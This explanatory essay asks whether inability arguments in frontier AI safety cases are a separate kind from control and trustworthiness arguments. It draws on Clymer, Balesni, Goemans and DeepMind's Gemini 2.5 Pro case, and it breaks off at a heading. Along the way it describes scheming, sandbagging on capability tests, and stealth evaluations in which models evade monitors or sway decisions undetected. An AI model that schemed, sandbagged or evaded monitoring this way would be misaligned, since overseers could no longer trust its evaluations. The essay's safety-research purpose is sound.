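# Whether Inability Arguments Are a Separate Kind of AI Safety Argument

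## What an inability argument claims, and what "limiting case" means

In an inability argument, a developer defends the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by arguing that it could not cause some particular harm in any realistic setting, even if someone removed every restriction. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the system, or that it would behave well even with a clear chance to do damage. It is not obvious that these are separate kinds of argument, though papers on the subject usually list them that way. The claim that a system cannot do harm might be a claim about safeguards in which the amount of safeguarding is zero, or a claim about the system's conduct, extended to cover every way that anyone could get it to behave.

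Inability arguments belong in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. Britain first introduced the method formally in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to aviation, railways and self-driving cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the range of conditions in which it holds, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

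An objective can be a number. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, mention a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the whole deployment period. If a safety case sets the threshold at ε (epsilon), "cannot" means "has less than an ε chance of", which already differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

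### Four families

Clymer and colleagues divide safety arguments into four families, which they introduce with the example of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, which holds wherever the owner keeps the diamond. A control argument is that the system could not cause the harm given the protective measures around it, even if it tried, as when the robber is an able adult in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause the harm even if it could, as when the robber is free and able to steal but does not. A deference argument relies on the word of AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers, much as an owner might take a security firm's word that the diamond is safe.

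Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adopted the scheme in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose an inability argument about hacking as their worked example because inability was the simplest and best understood of the families. Clymer and colleagues expected inability to be the first argument developers would rely on and the first they would no longer be able to use. A system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work, measured by value, would probably have some of the abilities that an inability argument has to rule out.

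### The six premises

In Clymer and colleagues' account, a standard inability argument has six premises. A harmless, invented example helps show what each requires. In this example, a newspaper gives a weekly prize for solving its cryptic crossword, and a company is about to release a small language model. The "harm" is that somebody wins the prize by having the model solve the crossword, and the company wants to show that this cannot happen.

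A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, first lists strategies that users or the model itself could use to cause the harm if nothing restricted the model, as though the company had published its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). For example, a reader could type in the crossword clues one at a time. A more determined reader could connect the model to a program that checks each guess against a dictionary and the letters already in the grid. Software of this kind, which gives a model tools, memory or a procedure for working through a task, is called scaffolding.

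Next the red team turns the strategies into proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that failing them implies being unable to do the dangerous one. For the crossword, the proxy could be a hundred unpublished clues that are easier than the prize ones. Running a model on such tasks is a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can perform a task. Real dangers often have to be tested by proxy because nobody wants to test the harm itself, but the inference then depends entirely on the choice of task.

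Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it fell short on proxy tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. One faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is above the paper's $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The outage shows that harm on this scale can get through ordinary controls without stealth, so failing a stealth test does not rule it out. But the outage was an accident, so it does not show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

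The test result supplies the premise that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The crossword team trains the model on written-out solutions to several thousand old clues and finds that it still solves only three new clues in a hundred. The training matters because one success demonstrates an ability, but a failure may only mean that nobody asked in the right way.

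A separate premise addresses that worry, which is that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability if the model has it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computation and fine-tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues list several ways fine-tuning can fail to elicit an ability. The training itself may fail, or the examples may be too few or too similar. The model may also have a better method than the one in the demonstrations. If the crossword team's examples all analyse the wordplay, but the model would do better by guessing from the definition and the letter pattern, training on those examples could hide what it can do. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Goemans and colleagues distinguish ordinary lack of effort by the testers from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model on a test and needs separate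 tests.

The infant in the analogy will learn to walk, and a model may also gain abilities, so the argument needs the further premise that the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use. For example, a model trained on its users' conversations might learn crossword setters' tricks from crossword fans. Developers can watch for such changes, but this only helps if they can still withdraw the model. They can also leave a margin of safety, which is the gap between what the model did in tests and what it would have to do to cause the harm. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of better prompting and scaffolding and for further training with over 10% of the original computation, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

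Finally, the testers must be about as capable as the people and the model they stand in for. They can miss some methods, as long as those methods would not improve the model's performance by more than the margin. A few days of effort may be enough to match casual readers, but may not be enough to match one obsessive with a home-made dictionary program. Goemans and colleagues also scale the required effort to the attacker, and point out that a state might hold training data that no evaluator has.

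Of the six, only the failure on the proxy tasks is a measurement of the model. The others concern the testers' imagination and skill, the attackers, and the future. The argument that a system "cannot" do something is therefore largely about what people have tried or might try, even though the word sounds like it describes a plain property of the system.

### Settings, elicitation and dispositions

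To compare the families it helps to put them in one form. The notation here is this reference's own, and none of the works cited uses it. Each family makes a claim of this shape: *the probability of harm stays below ε for every setting in K, every elicitation in E and every disposition in D.* In symbols:

P(harm | k, e, d) < ε for all k ∈ K, e ∈ E, d ∈ D

A setting k covers where the system runs, what surrounds it, and its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has there, such as internet access. An elicitation e is something done to draw out performance. A disposition d is all of the model's propensities taken together. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from the ability to do so. The families differ in how many settings, elicitations and dispositions they cover.

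| Family | Settings (K) | Elicitation (E) | Dispositions (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | All realistic settings, with or without safeguards | Anything realistic users or attackers could do, including fine-tuning | All, including the worst |
| Control | One protected setting | Whatever users and the model can manage inside it | All, including the worst |
| Trustworthiness | The settings of deployment, including those that offer a chance to do harm | Whatever users can do there | The model's actual one |

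In the crossword example, inability means the model cannot win the prize on any computer, however hard it or its user tries. Under control, the model might be an excellent solver, but it runs only on the newspaper's website, behind a filter that blocks anything resembling a clue. A trustworthy model has the clues and could solve the puzzle, but declines because the rules forbid help.

The table simplifies a few points. In a control argument, the worst disposition applies only to the parts of the system that the developer does not trust. Clymer and colleagues describe a watchdog model monitoring an agent. The agent may have the worst possible disposition, but the watchdog has to be reliable, and showing that takes a trustworthiness argument. They also say that both control and trustworthiness arguments require the developer to keep the weights secure. Control arguments require this because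 a thief could run the model without the controls, outside K. Trustworthiness arguments presumably require it because a thief could retrain the model and so replace the disposition that the argument was about. The standard inability argument does not require secure weights unless the developer plans to deal with later changes by monitoring.

What an inability argument claims also depends on what "all realistic settings" includes. Clymer and colleagues include unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define it as holding even without human attempts at prevention. These wordings are close, but they can cover different settings. A model with no safeguards and no internet connection satisfies the condition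 about safeguards, but it might do far more once somebody connects it. Balesni and colleagues add that arguing from missing affordances gets harder as systems grow more autonomous, because they might acquire the affordances themselves.

DeepMind's case shows how easily these sets can be left vague. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails, so E is unclear. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, so K is unclear too. Part of the company's reasoning also compared the model with employees under ordinary oversight. A claim that relies on that comparison covers only supervised settings, not every realistic one, even though the case is called an inability case.

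Inability and control arguments look more alike when the risk is divided another way. Balesni and colleagues write the probability of disaster from scheming as a product of three factors: the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that disaster follows if it does. Inability can lower the first factor, when the system is unable to scheme, or the third, when it schemes but is too weak to do damage. Control also lowers the third. A reader can't tell from the formula alone whether the third factor is small because the system is weak or because its safeguards are good.

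### Three senses of "limiting case"

A limiting case is what a general claim becomes when one of its variables takes an extreme value. For example, a circle is an ellipse with equal axes, so anything true of all ellipses is true of circles. Two pins and a loop of string will draw an ellipse, and the same method draws a circle if both pins are in the same hole. But circles have uses that other ellipses don't, such as cart wheels.

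Calling inability a limiting case of something else could likewise mean that the two claims have the same content, rest on the same evidence, or play the same role in a decision. If they had the same content, widening or emptying K, E or D would turn one claim into exactly the other.

Inability and control claims share the same evidence if the same tests support both. Often they nearly do, since Clymer and colleagues give control the same supporting sub-claims as inability, except that what must be ruled out is the AI evading the control measures. But inability does not always need tests. Balesni and colleagues say that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can conclude that it cannot process audio.

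Inability and control arguments can play different roles in a decision. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline once others have copied it. A strong enough inability argument could still support publication, but a control argument could not, because the developer could not enforce its controls on other people's copies. In other decisions, the two can be combined. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and treat DeepMind's inability case as a possible component of the company's own safety case. They suggest that customers could use such component cases to build a control argument. So an inability claim can be part of a control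 argument without being one itself, and two claims can share nearly all their evidence and still support different decisions.

Few authors argue the question of classification directly, so the three views here are partly reconstructions. The first is that inability is a separate kind of argument, because it concerns what a system has the power to do and relies on neither safeguards nor good motives. The second is that an inability argument is a control argument with an empty list of protective measures. The third takes up a question from Harding and Sharadin (2024), who ask in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* what people mean when they say that a model can do something. On this view, saying that a model "cannot" cause a harm is a claim about its behaviour, that it would not cause the harm under any realistic prompting, training or motive. An inability argument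 is then a trustworthiness argument that covers all of these conditions.

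## The view that inability is a separate kind of argument

On this view, an inability argument is a separate kind because it does not rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. The best support for the view is that many of the conditions that the different kinds of argument depend on have to hold for as long as the model is in use.

### What each argument depends on

Clymer and colleagues give prerequisites for each family, and Balesni and colleagues give assumptions for arguments about scheming. The table combines the two.

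| Condition | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals or leaks the weights | Not a prerequisite | Required | Required |
| The safeguards keep working | Not required | Required | Not required |
| The model keeps behaving well | Not required | Required only of trusted parts, such as a watchdog model | Required |
| The model stays too weak to cause the harm | Required in every realistic setting | Required only against the safeguards | Not required |

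Theft of a model's weights undermines control and trustworthiness arguments, but the thief cannot use the model to cause the harm if it is too weak to do so in anyone's hands.

Safeguards also need upkeep. Balesni and colleagues point out that human auditors become less vigilant after long periods without incident, that attackers find new methods, and that a scheming model might learn how the controls work and adapt to them. In the crossword example from the previous section, a reader might discover that the newspaper's filter lets through clues typed backwards, and somebody would have to notice and fix it. If the model couldn't solve crosswords, the broken filter wouldn't matter.

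A trustworthiness argument is difficult to make because it must show that good behaviour will continue in situations nobody tested. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming model that acts on only one in 10,000 good opportunities. A thousand tests would have about a one in ten chance of catching it, but in a million real opportunities it would act about a hundred times. A model that lacks the ability fails however often it tries. This is why *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* credits Google DeepMind's case with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. The advantage shrinks if a model might fail its tests on purpose, because the developer then has to judge its conduct as well as its ability.

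Clymer and colleagues give an example in which either inability or control can support the same conclusion. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic committed to specific measures to secure its weights if its systems became able to survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such a rule as being that a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and somebody monitors its actions well enough. The developer needs security and monitoring only if the inability argument fails. They sketch a full safety case in the same order, trying inability first, then control, then trustworthiness.

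The difference matters most when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can patch or retire independent copies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Inability is the only one of the three kinds of argument in the table that could support publication by itself. The developer would have to show that the model can't cause the harm, not just that it can't scheme. Balesni and colleagues warn that a person could train a model to insert flaws into code even if the model is incapable of scheming.

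Inability is the only one of the three arguments that could justify publication, but an argument outside the three, based on marginal risk, could also justify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that two findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model: how capable it became when they trained it for misuse, and how little it added to models already available. A marginal-risk argument can succeed even if the model can cause harm, provided that withholding it would prevent very little harm.

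### What "cannot" implies

A logical argument for separateness also follows from how Clymer and colleagues define the families, though they do not spell it out. If a model cannot cause a harm in any realistic setting, then it cannot and will not cause it in the setting where the developer deploys it. But a model that does not cause a harm in deployment may still be able to cause it, either there or in another realistic setting.

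Some invented figures show why. Suppose the newspaper will tolerate a 1% chance that somebody wins its weekly prize with the model's help. The model is an excellent solver, and the chance depends on where it runs and how it behaves:

| | On the newspaper's website, behind a filter | On a home computer, with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help cheats | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The model helps cheats | 0.5% | 60% |

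A control argument succeeds because it covers only the left-hand column, where both figures are below 1%. If the model actually refuses to help cheats, a trustworthiness argument, which covers the top row, also succeeds. An inability argument has to cover all four figures, and it fails because one of them is 60%. Control and trustworthiness arguments together do not establish inability, because neither covers a model that helps cheats on a home computer. If all four figures were below 1%, all three claims about the chance of harm would hold.

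In the notation of the previous section, a claim that holds for every setting in K, every elicitation in E and every disposition in D also holds for any smaller selection from them. The claim covers deployment only if the deployment setting is in K. If the newspaper gave its model access to the crossword setter's notes, tests run without the notes would not show what the model could do with them. An inability claim about one copy also does not automatically cover a thousand copies. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a large collection of AI systems might, by sharing insights, manage what no single one could.

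Inability also does not show that a system is trustworthy, even though it guarantees the same outcome. Clymer and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that would not cause the harm *even if it could*. The infant in their diamond analogy will not steal the diamond tonight, but this is no evidence about whether it will grow up to be a thief. Similarly, if a model later gains the missing ability, the developer will have learned nothing from its earlier inability about how it will use that ability.

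A more serious objection is that a limiting case also implies the general case without being implied by it. Every circle is an ellipse, for example, but most ellipses are not circles. If inability were a limiting case of control, one would therefore expect it to imply control without control implying it. This one-way implication shows that the two claims are different, but not that they are different in kind.

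Because this objection succeeds, the case for separateness must rest mainly on the comparison of prerequisites. That comparison describes inability arguments in their ideal form, so we should check whether a worked-out inability argument actually works without safeguards.

### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote the most detailed inability argument of this group. It is a template that a developer would fill in with its own results to argue that a system's limited hacking ability keeps cyber risk acceptable. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The researchers treat every claim as either true or false and leave degrees of confidence to later work.

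The broad claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words rather than as a probability because they thought nobody in 2024 could reliably turn test scores into a numerical risk.

The developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system would not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, which the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice.

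The developer can't test every possible risk model, so it looks for the easiest ones, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the system can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. At this step the developer has to show that its selection includes the easiest routes to serious harm. This is difficult partly because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. The inference also assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the model, which is not always true.

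The template then uses two sets of "capture the flag" challenges as proxy tasks. In these challenges, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the solver can find weaknesses, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The developer has to show that the challenges resemble the real work, or at least predict success at it.

It also has to show that the pass mark is in the right place. Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search solve 5 challenges out of 50, and apprentices solve 20. A non-expert who solves 20 with the system's help has moved up a tier. Goemans and colleagues recommend running experiments to find the real figures. They warn that volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the system happens to do badly.

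In the last step, the evaluation, testers can give people access to the system through a chat window or let it work through the challenges as an agent, with or without human supervision. Chat tests alone are not enough, because an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that does better than chatting would. The developer has to show that the scores stayed below the pass mark, that nobody made a significant mistake in running or interpreting the tests, and that the testers drew out as much of the system's ability as the attacker in the risk model could.

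Even well-run tests may support only a modest conclusion. The external reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case judged that its test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the proxy tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how far developers can rely on capability assessments when making decisions about risk.

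None of these steps depends on a safeguard, as the separate-kind view predicts. But the steps cover only conventional cyberattacks. The template has another branch for novel attacks, which testers may be unable to write tasks for because they don't resemble anything seen before. In that branch, the developer relies on other evidence. It monitors the system and how people use it, revises the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

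Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding without any safeguards, but monitoring a system and switching it off are safeguards in any ordinary sense, so this branch does not meet their own definition. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, especially when other people are using an open model, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* instead criticises the branch because the template attaches evidence to the claim without an argument to connect them.

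The template as a whole could not justify publishing a model's weights, because the developer could not take other people's copies offline. Goemans and colleagues accept that an open release may need more foresight and a more future-proof approach to risk.

### How wide the margin has to be

A developer who doesn't want to depend on withdrawing the model can try to show a wide margin of safety instead. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring dangerous abilities on a continuous scale, by testing the model on easier versions of a task and on its component steps. In the cyber template, the margin is a cautious pass mark, which leaves room for improvements that attackers keep secret and for training data that the evaluators don't have.

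How wide the margin has to be depends on how long it has to last. Let *c* be the model's performance in tests, *t* the performance that the harm requires, and *u(T)* the most that anyone could improve the model within a time *T*. These symbols are not from the papers. The argument then requires that

c + u(T) < t

for as long as anyone can use the model.

Suppose that winning the crossword prize takes 90 correct clues out of 100, and that better scaffolding and training can add 20 points a year. A model that now solves 3 clues would need more than four years to reach 90, and a model that solves 60 would need 18 months. If the company runs both models on its own servers and tests them again every six months, each argument only has to allow for 10 more points before the next test. Both models pass for now, and the company can withdraw the better one before it can win. If the company publishes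 the weights, *T* has no end date, and neither model passes unless its score levels off below 90.

Clymer and colleagues give developers two ways to deal with later advances. Developers can watch for the advances and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, which requires secure weights. Or they can forecast the model's abilities, for example from the relationship between training computation and performance, and show that a comfortable margin remains.

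The short list of prerequisites is therefore enough for an inability argument only when its margin is wide. When the margin is thin, the developer must also be able to withdraw the model, a condition that the table lists only for control and trustworthiness.

It is hard to say how large a margin is enough. Clymer and colleagues consider the early language model GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they ask for a large margin because, for AI systems in general, it is difficult to rule out that later scaffolding or other modifications will make them dangerous. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding. That is reasonable in their example, where users reach the model through the developer's own interface and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. If the weights were published, a new safety case at the end of that year would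 come too late to change anything.

Margins also tend to shrink from one model to the next. The reviewers of DeepMind's case observe that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make AI products more useful. The company is therefore working to add many of the abilities that its safety argument depends on models not having.

The classifications in these papers suggest that the boundary around inability arguments is less clear than the division into four families implies. Unlearning makes a model unable to do something by removing dangerous knowledge from it. Clymer and colleagues nevertheless class it as control, and in their version the developer keeps checking whether the model has relearned the facts and removes them again if it has. They class another argument under trustworthiness, although it is also about inability. The argument is that a model cannot pretend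 to have good goals if it lacks the necessary reasoning ability or knowledge of its own situation.

Balesni and colleagues also accept inability arguments that hold in only one setting. Their example is a model with superhuman persuasion skills that is used only as a classifier, sorting inputs into categories without writing out its reasoning. It cannot persuade anyone in that role, but someone has to keep it restricted to that role. If the developer published the weights, anyone could let the model write text.

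## The view that inability is control with the controls removed

On this view, inability and control arguments are the same kind of argument, and an inability argument is a control argument with no protective measures. If this is right, borderline cases like the persuasive model used only as a classifier would be easy to explain.

### The shared wording

The best textual support comes from Clymer and colleagues, who state in both their inability claim and their control claim that the AI systems "are not capable of causing unacceptable outcomes". The inability claim continues "in any realistic deployment setting", and the control claim continues "given control measures put in place by the developer". Their trustworthiness claim uses a different verb because it is about what the systems *would* do. They also describe the sub-claims supporting the inability and control claims as identical.

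In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply the same families of argument to a narrower danger, that of a model manipulating a company's employees into weakening its safeguards. For them, an inability argument shows that the model would fail even if it was motivated enough and "nothing else stood in its way". A control argument relies on obstacles that would prevent the model from succeeding.

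In the crossword example, the newspaper's filter could block nearly every clue, half of them, or none. As the company loosens the filter, it gets harder to argue that nobody can win the prize with the model's help. For a model that solves crosswords well, the argument soon fails. For a model that solves only 3 clues in 100, the argument still works with the filter off. By then it is an inability argument, but it is hard to identify an earlier point at which it stopped being a control argument.

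The notation from the previous section can express this. An inability argument required that c + u(T) < t, meaning that the model's performance in tests, plus any later improvement, falls short of what the harm requires. Let *r* be the extra performance that the model would need to get past the protective measures. A control argument then requires that

c + u(T) < t + r

and inability is the case where *r* is zero. Suppose that readers can only get past the filter by disguising the clues, and that a model has to be good enough to solve 98 ordinary clues to get 90 disguised ones right. Then *t* is 90 and *r* is 8. If we consider only this week's prize, so that nobody has time to improve the model, a model that solves 93 clues is safe behind the filter and unsafe without it.

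The control view can therefore answer the main argument for separateness, that inability arguments have fewer prerequisites. A developer who relies on *r* has to show that it will not fall to zero, as it would if the filter broke or a thief ran the model without the filter. If *r* is already zero, neither event can lower it.

If inability is a limiting case of control, inability arguments should need fewer assumptions than control arguments, and the assumptions that Balesni and colleagues list fit this. In their account, control arguments share the assumptions that capability evaluations make about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, and need four more. The red team must be better than the AI at defeating the control measures, the teams must have the right incentives, the measures must stay effective, and nobody may steal or tamper with the system. Without any control measures, only the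 first two still apply, and only in part, because inability arguments also need capable testers who want to find problems.

Removing the controls also simplifies the testing procedure. Balesni and colleagues propose a contest in which a blue team describes its protective measures, a red team proposes an attack and a way to test it, and a judge decides whether the proposal is fair and the result serious. If the attack works, the blue team has to change the measures, and the contest continues until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. With no measures to defend, only the red team's attacks are left, and the contest becomes an ordinary capability evaluation. But the developer can no longer repair a failed argument by adding a safeguard and trying again, because that would turn the inability argument into a control argument.

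### Three factors

The formula that Balesni and colleagues use for scheming makes the relationship easier to test, though it also shows where the reduction stops working. They write:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". To see what each factor covers, imagine that the crossword model wants to win the prize for itself.

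P(can scheme) is the chance that the model can work out that the newspaper's staff would stop it, and that it should therefore wait, get around them or change their minds. It must also be able to act on that conclusion.

P(will scheme | can scheme) is the chance that a model that can scheme has a hidden aim and pursues it. An argument that this factor is low is a trustworthiness argument. Balesni and colleagues use such arguments only as extra support because they think the science behind them is too immature.

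P(harm | will scheme) is the chance that a model that is already scheming gets the prize.

What Balesni and colleagues call *scheming inability* lowers P(can scheme). *Harm inability*, when the model is too weak to cause the harm, and *harm control*, when safeguards would stop it, both lower P(harm | will scheme). Some invented figures show the difference:

| Argument | Can scheme | Will scheme if it can | Harm if it schemes | Total risk | Total risk if the safeguards fail |
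|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Scheming inability | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Harm inability | 50% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Harm control | 50% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 2% |

The rows for harm inability and harm control differ only in the last column. The control view predicts this because both arguments lead to the same number and differ only in whether the safeguards contribute to it.

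Even if harm inability is control with the controls removed, scheming inability does not fit that description. Switching off the newspaper's filter does not change the model's ability to think of hiding its aims, so no change to the safeguards can turn a claim about the last factor into a claim about P(can scheme).

A supporter of the control view could reply that scheming inability also depends on safeguards, though less obviously. Its total in the table stays at 0.04% when the safeguards fail only because the formula leaves out harm that does not come from scheming. Balesni and colleagues explain that a model that cannot scheme is safe because its harmful behaviour is easy to catch, which assumes that somebody is checking. If nobody checked the entries, the crossword model could simply send one in under its own name.

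Balesni and colleagues also need to assume that a model unable to scheme will not cause the same sort of harm in another way. They suggest three ways to support this assumption, one of which is to show that control measures would catch such harmful behaviour. A developer may therefore need safeguards to conclude that a model is safe because it cannot scheme, even though the claim that it cannot scheme does not mention them.

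### Capabilities and affordances

Having more than one term for what a model can do helps in describing what a protective measure takes away from it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2023) distinguishes three sorts of capability by the affordances they assume.

A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it could get for itself. A chatbot in cold storage cannot chat until somebody loads it, but it keeps the absolute capability. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, might not be able to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, though, it can find a calculator,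 so the sum is within its reachable capabilities.

Guardrails restrict a system's affordances, and so its contextual and reachable capabilities, but they do not change its absolute capabilities. A control argument has to address reachable capabilities, because a model that cannot do something now might find a way to do it later. As a developer gives a model more affordances, its contextual capabilities get closer to its absolute ones. This fits the view that inability is control with the controls removed, because it places inability at one end of a scale that also includes control.

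Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent of each other, and say that an increase in either calls for more auditing. While a model is being trained on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities can grow a lot but its contextual capabilities hardly change, because all it can do at that point is predict more text. A developer can reduce risk by training a weaker model or by giving a strong one less access. These are different decisions made at different times, which counts in favour of treating inability and control as separate.

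Absolute capabilities are also too broad for an inability argument. Even a very weak model could win the prize if it had a hypothetical machine that solves any crossword, since it would only need to type in the clues. That is presumably why inability arguments only cover *realistic* settings. Where the scale ends therefore depends on a judgement about which affordances a model could realistically get, and removing every control doesn't settle that.

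### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of the control view because the company called it an inability case, even though one of its premises is about oversight. Its main claim was that the model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended.

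The argument was that severe harm requires both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was said not to have both, so it could not cause such harm.

The requirement for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that people under "default oversight", the ordinary supervision a company gives its staff, cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. An AI system under comparable oversight would have to be just as good. To support the requirement for situational awareness, DeepMind cited earlier work on how AI systems might come to deceive their developers.

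DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and hide what it had done. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program would miss it. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

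*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a step. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then modelled the system, listed ways it could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-cases against the most important steps. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

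The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias that developers may have towards their own products. They applied the standards of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or meant it only as research. Their criticisms concern how well the argument supports its conclusion, not whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

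They thought the eleven awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones. They found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two pointed weakly the other way. One of the latter two tested whether models could sabotage people's decisions, and models swayed the decision undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself. In use, it might have a memory, tools, and software that links many innocent-looking steps into a harmful sequence, so the whole system could be stealthier than the model alone.

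The premise about default oversight matters most for the control view. DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph claiming that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. They replied that ordinary oversight sometimes fails badly. In August 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. That loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so the case is a weaker counterexample than the CrowdStrike outage. It was also an accident rather than sabotage.

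The reviewers' doubts about applying the comparison to AI are more convincing. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model can share the same fault. People also tend to trust AI more and check it less over time. DeepMind had noted that AI systems act faster than people and that economic pressure might lead companies to supervise them less closely, but it resolved neither problem. As one remedy, the reviewers suggested limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight and treating the case as void wherever that oversight is missing, which would openly make it a control argument.

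On their first reading, the reviewers noticed that the text called the argument inability, but its discussion of human oversight suggested control. They listed this among the points they might have developed with more time. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues returned to the problem after trying to reuse DeepMind's case for their imagined robotics company. They wrote that one could argue that "what was described as an inability case was in fact a control case", since a customer who gets the model does not get Google's oversight with it. Two of them, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, had also worked on the review, so the later conclusion is not independent of the review.

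The view is probably still right, because an inability argument has to cover unmonitored servers and DeepMind's argument does not. DeepMind could defend the "inability" label by saying that every company supervises its staff, so default oversight can be taken for granted, but a model stolen and run on a thief's server would not have that oversight.

The case gives the control view only partial support. Barrett and colleagues describe a genuine inability case as one that makes no assumptions about control and oversight, which matches the idea of an empty list of measures. But removing the oversight from DeepMind's argument does not produce an inability argument. As the reviewers pointed out, a model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, so poor results on stealth tests would be weak evidence of what it could do unwatched.

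In the notation above, the stealth tests are about *r*, the difficulty that oversight adds. Without oversight, safety depends on whether the model falls short of *t*, the performance that the harm requires. To show that it does, DeepMind would need other tests, such as whether the model could write seriously damaging code at all. An inability claim may therefore be a control claim with the controls removed, even though removing them doesn't turn evidence for control into evidence for inability.

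### One setting or every setting

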